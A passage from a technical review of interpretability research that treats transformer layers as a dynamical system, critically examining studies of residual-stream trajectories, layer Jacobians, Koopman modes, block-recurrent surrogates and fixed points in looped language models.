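A circuit account could probably be extended to supply the same rule. A researcher would vary the strength gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their core neurons, record how each head and neuron responds, and look for the range where the Chinese response has switched on and few units are still changing. The sum of those responses determines the speed of the output, so the basin rule uses no information that the components lack. Its advantage is that it needs only the sum, which an experimenter can measure without first identifying which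 of thousands of neurons matter. If a handful of neurons turned out to control the switch between languages, a rule based on them might take less work and be more accurate, but nobody has tried this.

Cheng and colleagues' results also raise a question about removing the context. For refusal, most of the effect depends on what attention heads copy, and a probe that removes nearly all of a token's context cannot detect information arriving from the rest of the text. In an English document, later layers keep adding English context from earlier tokens, which could move the boundary between the two languages. Finlayson and colleagues do not specify whether the 20,000 test tokens kept their context.

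The quantitative evidence comes from steering one model in one direction, from English to Chinese. The two languages use different scripts and both have a great deal of training data, so their basins may be unusually distinct. No independent team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Repeating the test with Greek, or with a change of tone that can't be identified from any single token, would show whether low-speed points are good targets in general.

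## Measuring the flow through the whole stack of layers

The basin rule for steering uses only how quickly the output moves near one state. Other researchers have measured the whole trajectory, looking for structure in its shape or in how the layers pass on small disturbances. Many of these measurements only describe the path, but a few have led to predictions that could be checked by changing the state in a running model.

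### Speed and shape

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They recorded the last token's residual stream 64 times per passage, before each layer's attention heads and again before its MLP. Velocity, which they define as the distance between one recorded state and the next, was roughly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model, while successive states pointed in increasingly similar directions.

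A residual stream that grows longer with depth could produce both trends. A step of 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 is more than three times as fast as a step of 3 at right angles to a state of length 10, but it turns the state only about a third as far.

The researchers also reduced the 4,096 entries of each state to two numbers in two ways, with a trained network and by projecting the state onto the first two principal components. Both methods showed a curved path, and the researchers describe the dynamics as "remarkably low-dimensional". A two-dimensional plot is weak support for this, because even a random walk in thousands of dimensions traces a smooth curve when plotted along its first two principal components. The comparison with a random walk is relevant because Liu and colleagues found that successive updates in Pythia models point in nearly unrelated directions.

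Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, looked for convergence between related prompts in three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions, and computed an index at every layer:

convergence index = average distance between categories − average distance within a category

The index peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle-to-late layers, which the paper calls "attractor-like". But the index can rise while related prompts move apart. If the distances are 1.2 between categories and 1 within them, the index is 0.2. If every state vector then becomes ten times as long, the distances are 12 and 10 and the index is 2. A shrinking distance within categories would be evidence of an attractor. The effect disappeared in networks with random weights, so training produces it, but it may be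 clustering without contraction.

Pandey and colleagues also report "bifurcation" when an ambiguous word appears in two different sentences, because the word's states separate by a factor of up to 5.6 by the last layer. In dynamical systems theory, a bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies, such as when the anti-phase rhythm disappears as finger movements speed up. Attention brings in different information from each sentence, so the states would separate even without such a change.

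### Moving the state to a new point

Fernando and Guitchounts also disturbed the trajectory. They laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane of the first two principal components, replaced the state at a chosen layer with each grid point, and followed the result through about six more layers when that many remained.

States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back closer to the undisturbed path and varied less than those moved at layers 0 and 31. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far away. This does not fit the paper's abstract, which places the attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers, because recovery was worse at layer 0, the lowest, than at layer 23, almost three-quarters of the way through the model. The failure at layer 31 is uninformative because almost no computation remains after the last layer.

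The recovery at the other layers is also hard to interpret. A grid point specifies only two coordinates, and the researchers set all the others to their average over all passages and layers, which erased most of what the state held about the prompt. They judged the return in the same two-dimensional plane, so a state could return there without recovering the lost information. They used a single prompt and did not compare the result with a frozen run or an untrained network. They acknowledge that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts instead.

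### Loops and zigzags

In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts plot each entry of the residual stream against its own rate of change from one recording to the next. The curves made an average of 10.74 rotations over the 64 recordings. They compare these curves to unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that a system would repeat forever if undisturbed but leaves after the slightest push.

Any value that rises and falls circles clockwise in such a plot, whatever the cause. The horizontal axis shows the value and the vertical axis shows its rate of change, so the point moves right in the upper half, where the rate is positive, and left in the lower half, where it is negative. For example, a value that passes through 0, 1, 0 and −1 with rates of 1, 0, −1 and 0 visits the top, right, bottom and left of a circle. An average of 10.74 rotations means only that a typical entry rises and falls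 about once every three layers.

When the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, the average fell to about zero. This probably means they kept each value paired with its original rate, which breaks the link between a positive rate and a rising value. If they had recomputed the rates after shuffling, even random values would have circulated. A more demanding baseline would be a random walk with steps of the same sizes. To show a periodic orbit, they would also need to show that the whole state returns to an earlier point and then repeats its path, which they can't establish from a single entry.

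In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured how the final-layer state moves from one generated token to the next in two Llama models as they reasoned about law, science, code and maths. The cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes, so the state oscillates. Anderson suggests that attention and MLPs drive the reasoning in opposite directions. Because every measurement was taken at the final layer, the oscillation is not evidence about whether states settle smoothly from layer to layer.

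The value of −0.4 is also close to what unrelated states would give. If a, b and c are independent random vectors, the steps b − a and c − b contain b with opposite signs, so their cosine averages about −0.5. Over layers, the baseline is 0, because each residual stream state is the previous state plus an update, and unrelated updates have an average cosine of 0. The average cosine of −0.2 that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers' updates is therefore evidence that these updates partly oppose each other.

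### Motion without location

Velocities and displacements leave out where the state is. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) measures the effect of this omission. A language model reads a question with each of several candidate answers, and a separately trained detector uses the residual stream to pick the correct one. One version of the detector receives only the change in the state from each layer to the next. The full version also receives the directions of the states at six layers and a coarse location (which of 128 learned regions the answer's last state falls in).

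Adding location information raised the detector's accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points on reasoning benchmarks it had not trained on. After training on a set of science questions, for example, the full version averaged 75.2% on the other benchmarks and the motion-only version 63.2%. Making the motion-only detector four times as wide did not close the gap. The paper concludes that motion "under-determines the computation".

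The residual equation helps explain this result, because the same update can improve one state and worsen another. A detector that also received the first state could in principle add up the updates and reconstruct every later state. The result is therefore evidence against summaries that keep only the motion, not against dynamical descriptions that include both the states and the layer maps. It also shows what a detector can read from the residual stream, which may differ from what the model uses.

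### How the response narrows

A layer's Jacobian describes how its output would change if its input state were slightly different, which a single trajectory doesn't show. In their 2026 study, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They then multiplied the Jacobians together to estimate how a small disturbance at the first layer would affect the final state.

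To summarise how many directions matter, they used effective rank. If σ_i is the factor by which the product stretches its i-th direction, then

p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i · log p_i)

Four equal factors give an effective rank of 4. Factors of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because the first direction accounts for 97% of the squared response.

Llama's effective rank of 6.7 for the whole stack compares with about 436 for its last layer alone. In Gemma, whose states have 2,560 entries, the figure for the whole stack was 5.9. For OLMo, the researchers could compare the network before and after training:

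| OLMo 3 7B | Last layer alone | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 4,006 | about 326 |
| After training | not given here | about 42 |

Some of this narrowing comes from multiplying many layers. If every layer stretched the same direction 20% more than the others, 32 layers would stretch it about 340 times as much. The untrained stack already narrowed considerably, and training reduced its effective rank to about an eighth of its untrained value.

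Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the result as a limit on how many independent features can pass from input to output. This interpretation is too strong, because effective rank weights directions by their share of the response and does not count how many get through. In the example with factors of 10, 1, 1 and 1, all four directions get through. The researchers also ran each layer on a single token, with no other tokens to attend to. In an ordinary forward pass, much of what reaches the last token comes from earlier tokens, and these Jacobians leave out how a disturbance changes the attention paid to those tokens.

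About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians were complex, meaning they describe turning as well as stretching. The paper presents this as evidence of rotational dynamics, but the figure needs a baseline, as the loops in the earlier study did. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

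### Removing non-normality

The more informative part of the study concerns non-normality. A matrix is normal if it has a complete set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Its largest eigenvalue then gives the most by which it can stretch any vector. A non-normal matrix can stretch some vectors much more than its eigenvalues suggest, as the two matrices that amplified each other's output did. One measure of non-normality is

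δ = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖J‖

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J and the λ_i are its eigenvalues. The value is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 when the eigenvalues account for little of the matrix's size. In Llama, it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones, mainly because the skip connection makes up more of the Jacobian there.

To test whether non-normality causes the narrowing, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which writes any square matrix as

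J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Q and its inverse Q* switch to a set of perpendicular axes and back. Λ contains the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N contains only entries above the diagonal, which pass a disturbance from one axis to another. The researchers multiplied N by a number c in every layer, leaving Q and the eigenvalues alone, and recomputed the effective rank of the whole stack:

| Model | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
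|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing N made the response about six times as broad in each model. In untrained OLMo, changing N had almost no effect. Replacing N with random entries of the same total size broadened the response instead of narrowing it, to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The narrowing therefore depends on how training arranged these entries, not just on how large they are.

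The paper says that removing N "largely" dissolves the bottleneck. This is fair for OLMo, where the effective rank returned almost to its untrained value of 326. But in Llama it rose only to 45 out of 4,096, so most of the narrowing remained. Listing the eigenvalues in a different order can also change Q and N, and therefore what is left when c is 0.

More importantly, the researchers changed only a product of matrices. They did not put the altered layers back into Llama and test its predictions, and N does not correspond to a set of heads or neurons they could have ablated. The experiment explains one property of the linear approximation by another, which is useful for understanding the Jacobians but does not show how to change the model's behaviour.

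Effective rank ignores the overall size of the Jacobian product, and restoring N to the trained stack raised that size by several orders of magnitude. The layers can therefore reduce the number of directions that matter while greatly amplifying disturbances along those directions, whereas an attractor requires disturbances to shrink.

### Whether neighbouring layers line up

Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions that dominate each layer's output response in Llama with the 64 to which the next layer responds most strongly. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets span the same space, the average score was 0.016, the same as for unrelated sets. One perfectly matched direction would have roughly doubled the score. If the layers formed a coordinated flow, one might expect more overlap, because each layer would amplify the directions to which the next is most sensitive.

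Gemma scored slightly below chance, while trained OLMo scored twice its chance level. Without the skip connection, OLMo's score rose to 3.8 times chance and was highest in the middle layers, but Llama's was still only 1.2 times chance. The paper cites earlier work on more than 30 models that did find alignment across layers, so the difference in results may come partly from how researchers compute the Jacobians.

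These results make it harder to describe the narrowing as a flow along a shared channel. The skip connection can carry a disturbance past several layers that barely respond to it, until it reaches one that responds more strongly. The overall response could then narrow even if neighbouring layers act on different directions. Farid's finding that successive layers in trained Pythia models stretch different directions fits this explanation.

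The researchers also grouped the entries of the residual stream by how their values vary together. In 24 of trained OLMo's 32 layers, the Jacobian amplified entries linked to several groups more than entries linked mainly to one. No layer showed this before training. The typical difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in 13 of Gemma's 42 layers it went the other way. This connects two summaries of the same network, but the researchers didn't change the entries to test whether the connection affects the output.

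### A linear model that predicts where to push

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, used Jacobians to make predictions about the running model. They wanted to know how much a small push at each layer would change the final state along a chosen concept direction, such as the one separating positive from negative reviews. Their method has four steps:

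1. At each layer, take the difference between the last token's average states for two classes of prompts, scaled to length 1, as the concept direction v.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save its trajectory. Compute how each layer would change small displacements from that trajectory, with the states of all earlier tokens held fixed.
3. Keep only 32 directions at each layer. One is v, and the other 31 are directions into which the preceding layers tend to turn a push along v.
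4. Multiply the resulting 32 × 32 matrices to predict the effect of a push at any layer on the final state.

Holding the earlier tokens fixed does not change the result here, because they cannot attend to the last token, so changing it would not affect them. Unlike the single-token Jacobians in Fernando and Guitchounts' study, these matrices also include the last token's attention to its context.

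The predicted effect of a push at layer k, called its gain, is

gain(k) = C · A(L−1) ⋯ A(k+1) · B(k)

B(k) is the push after it has passed through layer k, each A is the reduced matrix for one later layer, and C reads off the concept direction at the end. The researchers compared these predictions with the effects of actual pushes on prompts not used for fitting. In GPT-2 Large, the predicted and measured rankings of the layers correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown. The best layer varied by task, so a fixed rule such as always steering at the last layer would not have done as well.

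With the same 32 directions, the average rank correlation was 0.77 in GPT-2 Small, 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large. Nettasinghe and Joseph call this a scaling principle, but three models from one family are not enough to establish one, especially when most of the increase comes between Medium and Large.

The gains also determine how to spread a push over several layers. If u_k is the strength of the push at layer k, the researchers define its energy as the sum of the squared strengths. The cheapest way to reach a target is to make each strength proportional to that layer's gain. Suppose two layers have gains of 3 and 1, and the target is a total shift of 1:

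| Strengths at the two layers | Total shift | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 (proportional to gain) | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 (equal) | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0 and 1 (second layer only) | 1 | 1 |

In the full GPT-2 Large, the proportional schedule took the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Pushing equally at all layers generally took more, often two to five times as much, and pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much.

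This is a clear case of a dynamical description predicting the results of interventions and helping researchers choose better places to intervene. The description doesn't depend on attractors, basins or a shared map, and it doesn't require identifying the heads and MLPs responsible, because the Jacobians combine all of their responses.

However, the comparison with simpler methods is incomplete. An experimenter could push each layer once on a set of training prompts, record the effects and use those measured gains on new prompts. This would need no reduced model and might work equally well. Unlike this method, the reduced model shows that 32 directions are enough to carry the relevant response through GPT-2 Large.

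Its range is also limited. The main test used pushes of length only 0.1 and measured movement of the final state, not changes in the model's text. A linear model also can't predict where an activation plateau ends or how hard to push a state from one basin into another, which the basin rule addresses. This method is for deciding how to distribute a small push over layers.

### One linear map or many

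Koopman methods are meant to give a linear description that holds for many prompts, not just near one trajectory. They track a list of functions of the state, chosen so that each step multiplies the list by a matrix. For example, under the map x → x², x changes nonlinearly, but log x doubles at each step. The matrix's eigenvectors are called modes, and their eigenvalues describe how quickly each mode grows or fades.

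*Intrinsic Structure*, from August 2026, fits a separate matrix for each layer it studies. It shows that the eigenvalues become more consistent between independent samples as the samples grow, so they reflect the model and not just the particular texts. To test whether the modes also matter for behaviour, the researchers removed them at layer 9 of GPT-2 small while the model worked on the "Mary and John" task:

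| Directions removed | Fall in the margin, 8 removed | Fall in the margin, 32 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Random directions | 7% or less | 7% or less |

The modes carry relevant information, but ordinary principal components control this behaviour better. The modes also matched the known name-copying heads poorly. Although the eigenvalues were stable, the 16 most important modes varied considerably between samples, so they did not provide a stable set of parts to intervene on.

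Koopman modes should predict later states better than principal components do, because principal components describe only the variation at one layer. In a test, principal components still predicted better, but their lead shrank by a factor of about four as the prediction gap grew from one layer to nine.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, from November 2026, fits a separate matrix for each of 57 school and professional subjects, with one matrix covering all the layers, in seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Despite the name, the final method is linear regression on the states themselves, because the nonlinear functions the researchers tried gave much larger errors. The 50 most prominent modes form a "fingerprint" of a subject. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's prompts matched 97% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with about 2% by chance.

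These fingerprints may reflect what the states contain rather than how the layers change them. The paper acknowledges that a subject's average state, or its principal components, might identify the subject equally well, but it does not test this or intervene on the modes.

The claim that one matrix describes the layers should also be compared with a baseline that predicts no change. On five subjects, the matrix predicted the next state with an average error of 19.0% of that state's length, compared with 24.5% for the baseline, a reduction of a little over a fifth. The paper reports that the matrix explains about 99% of the variance in the middle layers, but by its formula any prediction within 10% of the true state would score that high. At the first layer, the matrix explained none of the variance.

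*Intrinsic Structure* compared the two approaches directly, on transitions that it had not used for fitting:

| Model | Error with one map for all layers | Error with a map for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Separate maps reduced the error by 16% to 39%. The eigenvalues of neighbouring layers also differed several times more than sampling error could explain. The two studies are compatible because one matrix can capture an average tendency the layers share while missing what is specific to each.

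Powers of a single matrix describe many steps of a recurrent network, and an average tendency is not enough to recover that predictive power. In the November study, the matrix receives the true state before every prediction, so errors cannot build up. A stricter test would apply the matrix repeatedly to a single early state and compare the result with the model's state ten or twenty layers later.

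## Recovering a shared map with repeated layers

A single linear matrix is a poor substitute for a language model's separate layers, but a single nonlinear map might do better. If a trained transformer came close to applying one such map repeatedly, researchers could use "attractor" and "basin" in their strict senses, along with the fixed-point methods that work on recurrent networks.

### Clustering when the weights never change

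The theory is simplest for attention alone. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles on a sphere, because normalisation keeps their vectors at a fixed length. Depth becomes a continuous time t, and the weights are the same at all times. In the case they study most, the velocity of token i is

dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j A_ij · x_j )

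Here A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, and P_i removes the part of the sum that would change the length of x_i. Attention is stronger between tokens that point in similar directions, so each token moves towards a weighted average in which the tokens closest to it in direction have the largest weights.

The tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly until all the tokens sit at one point. The states in which all tokens coincide form an attractor in the strict sense, but a model that reached it would have lost every difference between its tokens. Any useful computation has to happen earlier, in the long phase with several clusters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews the conditions that preserve this phase. The theory leaves out MLPs, and the first paper in this line, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention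 dynamics* (2023), also left out normalisation.

Tokens can converge without correcting errors. If two tokens on a circle start at 0° and 60° and attract each other equally, they meet at 30°. If a disturbance first moves the second token to 100°, they meet at 50° instead. The tokens still converge, but the 40° disturbance has permanently shifted their meeting point by 20°.

Geshkovski and colleagues examined ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model whose 24 layers all use the same weights. They ran it on one Wikipedia paragraph and found that more pairs of tokens pointed the same way at each successive stage, and still more did when they applied the shared layer 48 times. MLPs and trained weights therefore don't prevent clustering. But the tokens were still drawing together at layer 24, where the model normally stops, so it produces its output before the tokens reach the attractor. Farid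 found no such trend in GPT-2, whose layers have separate weights.

Sharing weights does not guarantee that states settle either. The proofs of convergence rely on symmetric weights, which make the tokens climb an energy function until they reach an equilibrium, and training imposes no such symmetry. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, kept the weights constant but otherwise unrestricted, and studied three tokens on an ellipse. The value matrix determines what tokens pass to one another. If it has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, the three tokens can circle together forever, completing each turn in a time of 2π/κ. Each turn multiplies small differences between them by

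e^(−2πa/κ)

With κ = 2.3, this factor is 0.58 if a is 0.2 and 1.15 if a is −0.05. In the first case the tokens synchronize after a small disturbance, and in the second they drift apart. Simulations of the second case with sharply focused attention gave strong evidence of chaos, but not proof. Small differences between two runs doubled about every six units of time, or a little more than two turns. In a larger system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 growth rates that Mireles James computed were clearly positive. With a shared map, researchers can therefore use the strict terms, but they may find that errors grow.

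### Twelve layers from two or three blocks

Ordinary transformers don't share weights, but their layers may still do similar things. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested this on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra class token collects a summary of the whole image. Their block-recurrent hypothesis holds that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can replace all the layers at the same computing cost. For 12 layers and two blocks B1 and B2, it says that

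h(12) ≈ B2⁵( B1⁷( h(0) ) )

where the exponents count repetitions. The states after layers 1 to 11 have to match as well, which rules out a surrogate that does all the work in one block.

The researchers measured how closely each token's direction at one layer matched its direction at every other layer. They then split the layers into consecutive groups to maximize the average similarity within groups. For the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used image model, the two-group split was layers 1–7 and 8–12, and the three-group split was layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

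Similar states do not imply similar computations, because a layer that barely changes the state also leaves it similar. Jacobs and colleagues therefore trained surrogates in two stages:

1. Each block learns its own group of layers separately. It predicts each state partly from the true state before it and partly from its own previous prediction. The true states count for less and less, and drop out after five of the 20 passes through the data.
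2. The researchers join the blocks and train them together from the first layer to the last, using only the surrogate's own predictions.

The second source of input is essential. A surrogate trained only on true states reached 3.9% accuracy when run on its own, because its errors built up. The one-matrix Koopman fit was not tested this way.

The researchers then trained simple read-outs on the final states to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, label every region of an image, and estimate distances.

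| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Region labelling (higher is better) | Distance error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Surrogate, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Surrogate, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 Small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 Base, the original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The two-block surrogate keeps 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet but only 83% on region labelling. With three blocks, these figures rise to 98% and 91%. Even the four-block surrogate does worse than DINOv2 Small on both detailed tasks. Repeated blocks evidently preserve the summary of an image better than the information about each patch.

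The swap test is better evidence about the original network because it involves no surrogate. Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 Base with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copies came from the same group and collapsed when they came from a different one. But layers in different groups tend to be further apart, and neighbouring layers are often interchangeable in language models too. Comparing swaps within a group to swaps of the same distance across a boundary would show how much the groups themselves matter.

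### What a surrogate leaves open

Untrained vision transformers were easier to reproduce with repeated blocks than trained ones, so a good surrogate is not evidence of something that training added. Removing the skip connections from an untrained network made it only slightly harder to reproduce. Training with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random, made the layers more alike and the surrogates more accurate, while letting a network overfit its training images made the surrogates worse. The paper concludes that repetition comes partly from the architecture and partly from learning.

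In the best surrogates, the map also changes with depth within each group, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge, because each block receives the number of the layer it is imitating and rescales its outputs accordingly. Adding the layer number raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development. A strictly repeated block might therefore lose only a few points, but the strict definition of an attractor applies only to a block of that kind.

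A deeper problem is that a single map can reproduce almost any path. The sequence 1, 3, 4, 9 looks irregular, but any function that takes 1 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 9 generates it. What limits a surrogate is its size, since one block about as large as a single layer has to imitate up to seven layers on a great many images. That makes the good fit informative about the paths that real images produce, but it says little about states near those paths, which determine stability. Suppose two layers of an original network apply

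layer 1: x → 2x − 12

layer 2: x → 2x − 6

Starting from 8, the original layers give 4 and then 2. A surrogate that halves x twice produces the same path. If the starting point moves to 9, however, the original ends at 6 and the surrogate at 2.25. The original multiplies the disturbance by four, while the surrogate divides it by four. In one dimension, training on many starting points would expose this mismatch, but in hundreds of dimensions, training on real images leaves many directions of disturbance untested.

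Jacobs and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring the dynamics in an original network, the larger DINOv2 Giant. Its states grow longer with depth, so the team tracked only their directions. These turned steadily towards their final values, and the directions for images of the same class ended up in the same region, which the paper calls an angular attractor. But the similarity between a state and the final state has to reach 1 at the last layer, whatever path the state takes. Directions also turn more slowly as states lengthen.

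To test for self-correction, they added random noise at one layer and found that the direction of the disturbed state moved back towards that of the undisturbed one. Dilution alone would do this in a network whose states grow, because the noise becomes a smaller share of the state, and they did not compare the result with a frozen run. The paper is inconsistent about how the effect depends on depth, but its main text says that noise shifted the final patch tokens less when it was added later. If later layers removed errors, late noise should shift the tokens more, because fewer layers would remain to correct it. Dilution fits this result better, since the states are longer by the time late noise is added.

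A linear map fitted to the directions had eigenvalues just below 1, which the researchers interpret as weak contraction. They note that scaling all states to length 1 explains why no eigenvalues were larger. They did not report fixed points of the surrogate's blocks or use the surrogate to predict how the original model responds to a disturbance, although being able to do both is the main advantage of a shared map.

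### Repeating layers in a trained language model

Language models allow a more direct test. If some layers act as successive steps of one map that converges on an answer, running them again should do little harm and might help. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, using Google's Gemma 2 2B without retraining it. They ran each possible range of consecutive layers three times and measured accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Accuracy was lower than the unmodified model's for every range, and for some it fell nearly to chance. Balef and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a single layer of a language model also severely reduced its performance.

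Repetition changes the length of the state as well as its content, so some of the damage may come from the change in scale. Lys and colleagues therefore averaged the state after each pass with the original state and those from earlier passes. The best range to repeat in Gemma 2 2B was layers 10 to 13, near the middle. Repeating them with averaging raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.5% on WinoGrande and from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A different way of averaging gave 26.4% on GSM8K. This gain of 1.4 points was the largest in the study, but only slightly more than the margin of error of 1.2 points. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed, with small losses on two of the five tests whichever average was used.

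Random noise of the same size as the loop's changes usually lowered accuracy slightly, so those changes probably carry some useful information. But averaging also keeps the state close to where it would have been without the loop. The small gains may reflect a little extra refinement, but plain repetition failed, which suggests that these layers do not already form a converging loop.

### Models trained to loop

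Some language models repeat a block of layers by design. The best-studied is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers first turn the text into a set of vectors e. A core of four layers then starts from a random state and runs again and again, and two final layers produce the prediction. Each pass through the core computes

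s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

where s is the state and R is the core. During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32.

The core receives e on every pass, so it can forget errors without forgetting its input. A simple rule of this kind is

s → (s + e)/2

If e is 6, starting states of 0 and 20 reach 5.25 and 7.75 after three passes and eventually approach 6. If e is 2, they approach 2. The input determines where the state ends, and the starting point matters less with more passes. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the core the current pass number, as the vision surrogates' blocks receive the layer number, and found that the resulting models could not make use of more passes than were used in training.

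*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies the strict definition of an attractor to such models without modification. Whether real ones have attractors is an empirical question. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them for 128 passes on maths problems and measured how far each state was from the last one:

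| Model | Layers in the loop | Passes in training | Input added on every pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

In the three models that settle, each layer of the loop has its own resting state. The residual stream therefore still changes within each pass, but it repeats the same cycle every time. The alternating halving layers behave the same way.

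A few tokens never settle. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some of Huginn's states orbit when the prompt involves numbers. Blayney and colleagues found orbits or steady drifts in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, and 0.14% when a long description of the model's persona came first. They counted a token as settled if its direction stayed within about 18° of the final one for at least 90% of the passes, so they would have missed smaller orbits. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) cites work in which looped models had the same design, training objective and performance, yet some came to rest and others stayed in bounded motion. Nobody has established whether such motion helps the computation or is just a slow approach to rest.

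### Whether settled states resist disturbance

A state that stops moving is an attractor only if nearby states also move toward it. The best evidence that disturbances fade in looped models comes from an attempt to save memory. Attention heads normally store separate information about each earlier token on every pass. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving the current token the earlier tokens' final information from the start leads to the same fixed point, provided that the earlier tokens settle and the current token's update is contracting. Under those conditions, later passes erase the effect of the substitution.

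The prediction separates the models correctly. Using only the final information hardly changes Huginn's accuracy on maths problems, but Ouro's accuracy collapses. Huang and colleagues also showed that training decides which behaviour a model acquires. They trained two versions of a model with five passes. In one, the learning signal travelled back through all five passes, and in the other through only the last two:

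| Learning signal covers | Increase in perplexity with 64 passes | Increase with final information only |
|---|---|---|
| All five passes | More than 25% | 21% |
| Last two passes | At most 2% | At most 3% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Both versions apply one shared map, but only the second behaves as if it has stable fixed points. As with recurrent networks, dynamical vocabulary lets us predict the effect of an intervention we would not have thought of from a list of heads. The prediction is useful in practice because, with five passes, keeping only the information from the final pass makes the stored memory three times smaller.

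To control stability directly, Blayney and colleagues took a small version of Parcae and multiplied the part of the state carried from one pass to the next by a fixed number ρ. Without the nonlinear part of the update, a starting difference of 1 would shrink to ρⁿ after n passes, which is about 0.00002 for ρ = 0.25 and n = 8, and would not shrink at all for ρ = 1. Training used at most 16 passes. The model with ρ = 0.25 remained stable up to 128 passes, while the states of the model with ρ = 1 kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

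### When extra passes help

Stability lets a model run longer without getting worse, but doesn't ensure that it gets better. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn improves with more passes, and that it keeps improving for more passes on maths problems than on simple science questions. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) puts the useful range at up to 50 passes, and notes that each pass adds computing time and, in standard implementations, memory.

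Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, compared looping with ordinary depth in models of about 200 million parameters. They let each of 12 layers repeat up to three times, and measured prediction error on maths text in bits per byte:

| Model | Maths error (lower is better) | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no loops | 2.163 | 47.7% |
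| 12 layers, up to 3 passes each | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| 12 layers, up to 7 passes each | 1.659 | 49.8% |
| 36 separate layers | 1.801 | 52.3% |

A looped model beat one with three times as many separate layers on maths but not on commonsense questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. Raising the limit on passes from three to seven added little. Later layers repeated more than early ones. Frey and colleagues gave each pass its own learned scale, so the loops don't apply a strictly fixed map.

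### From looped models back to ordinary ones

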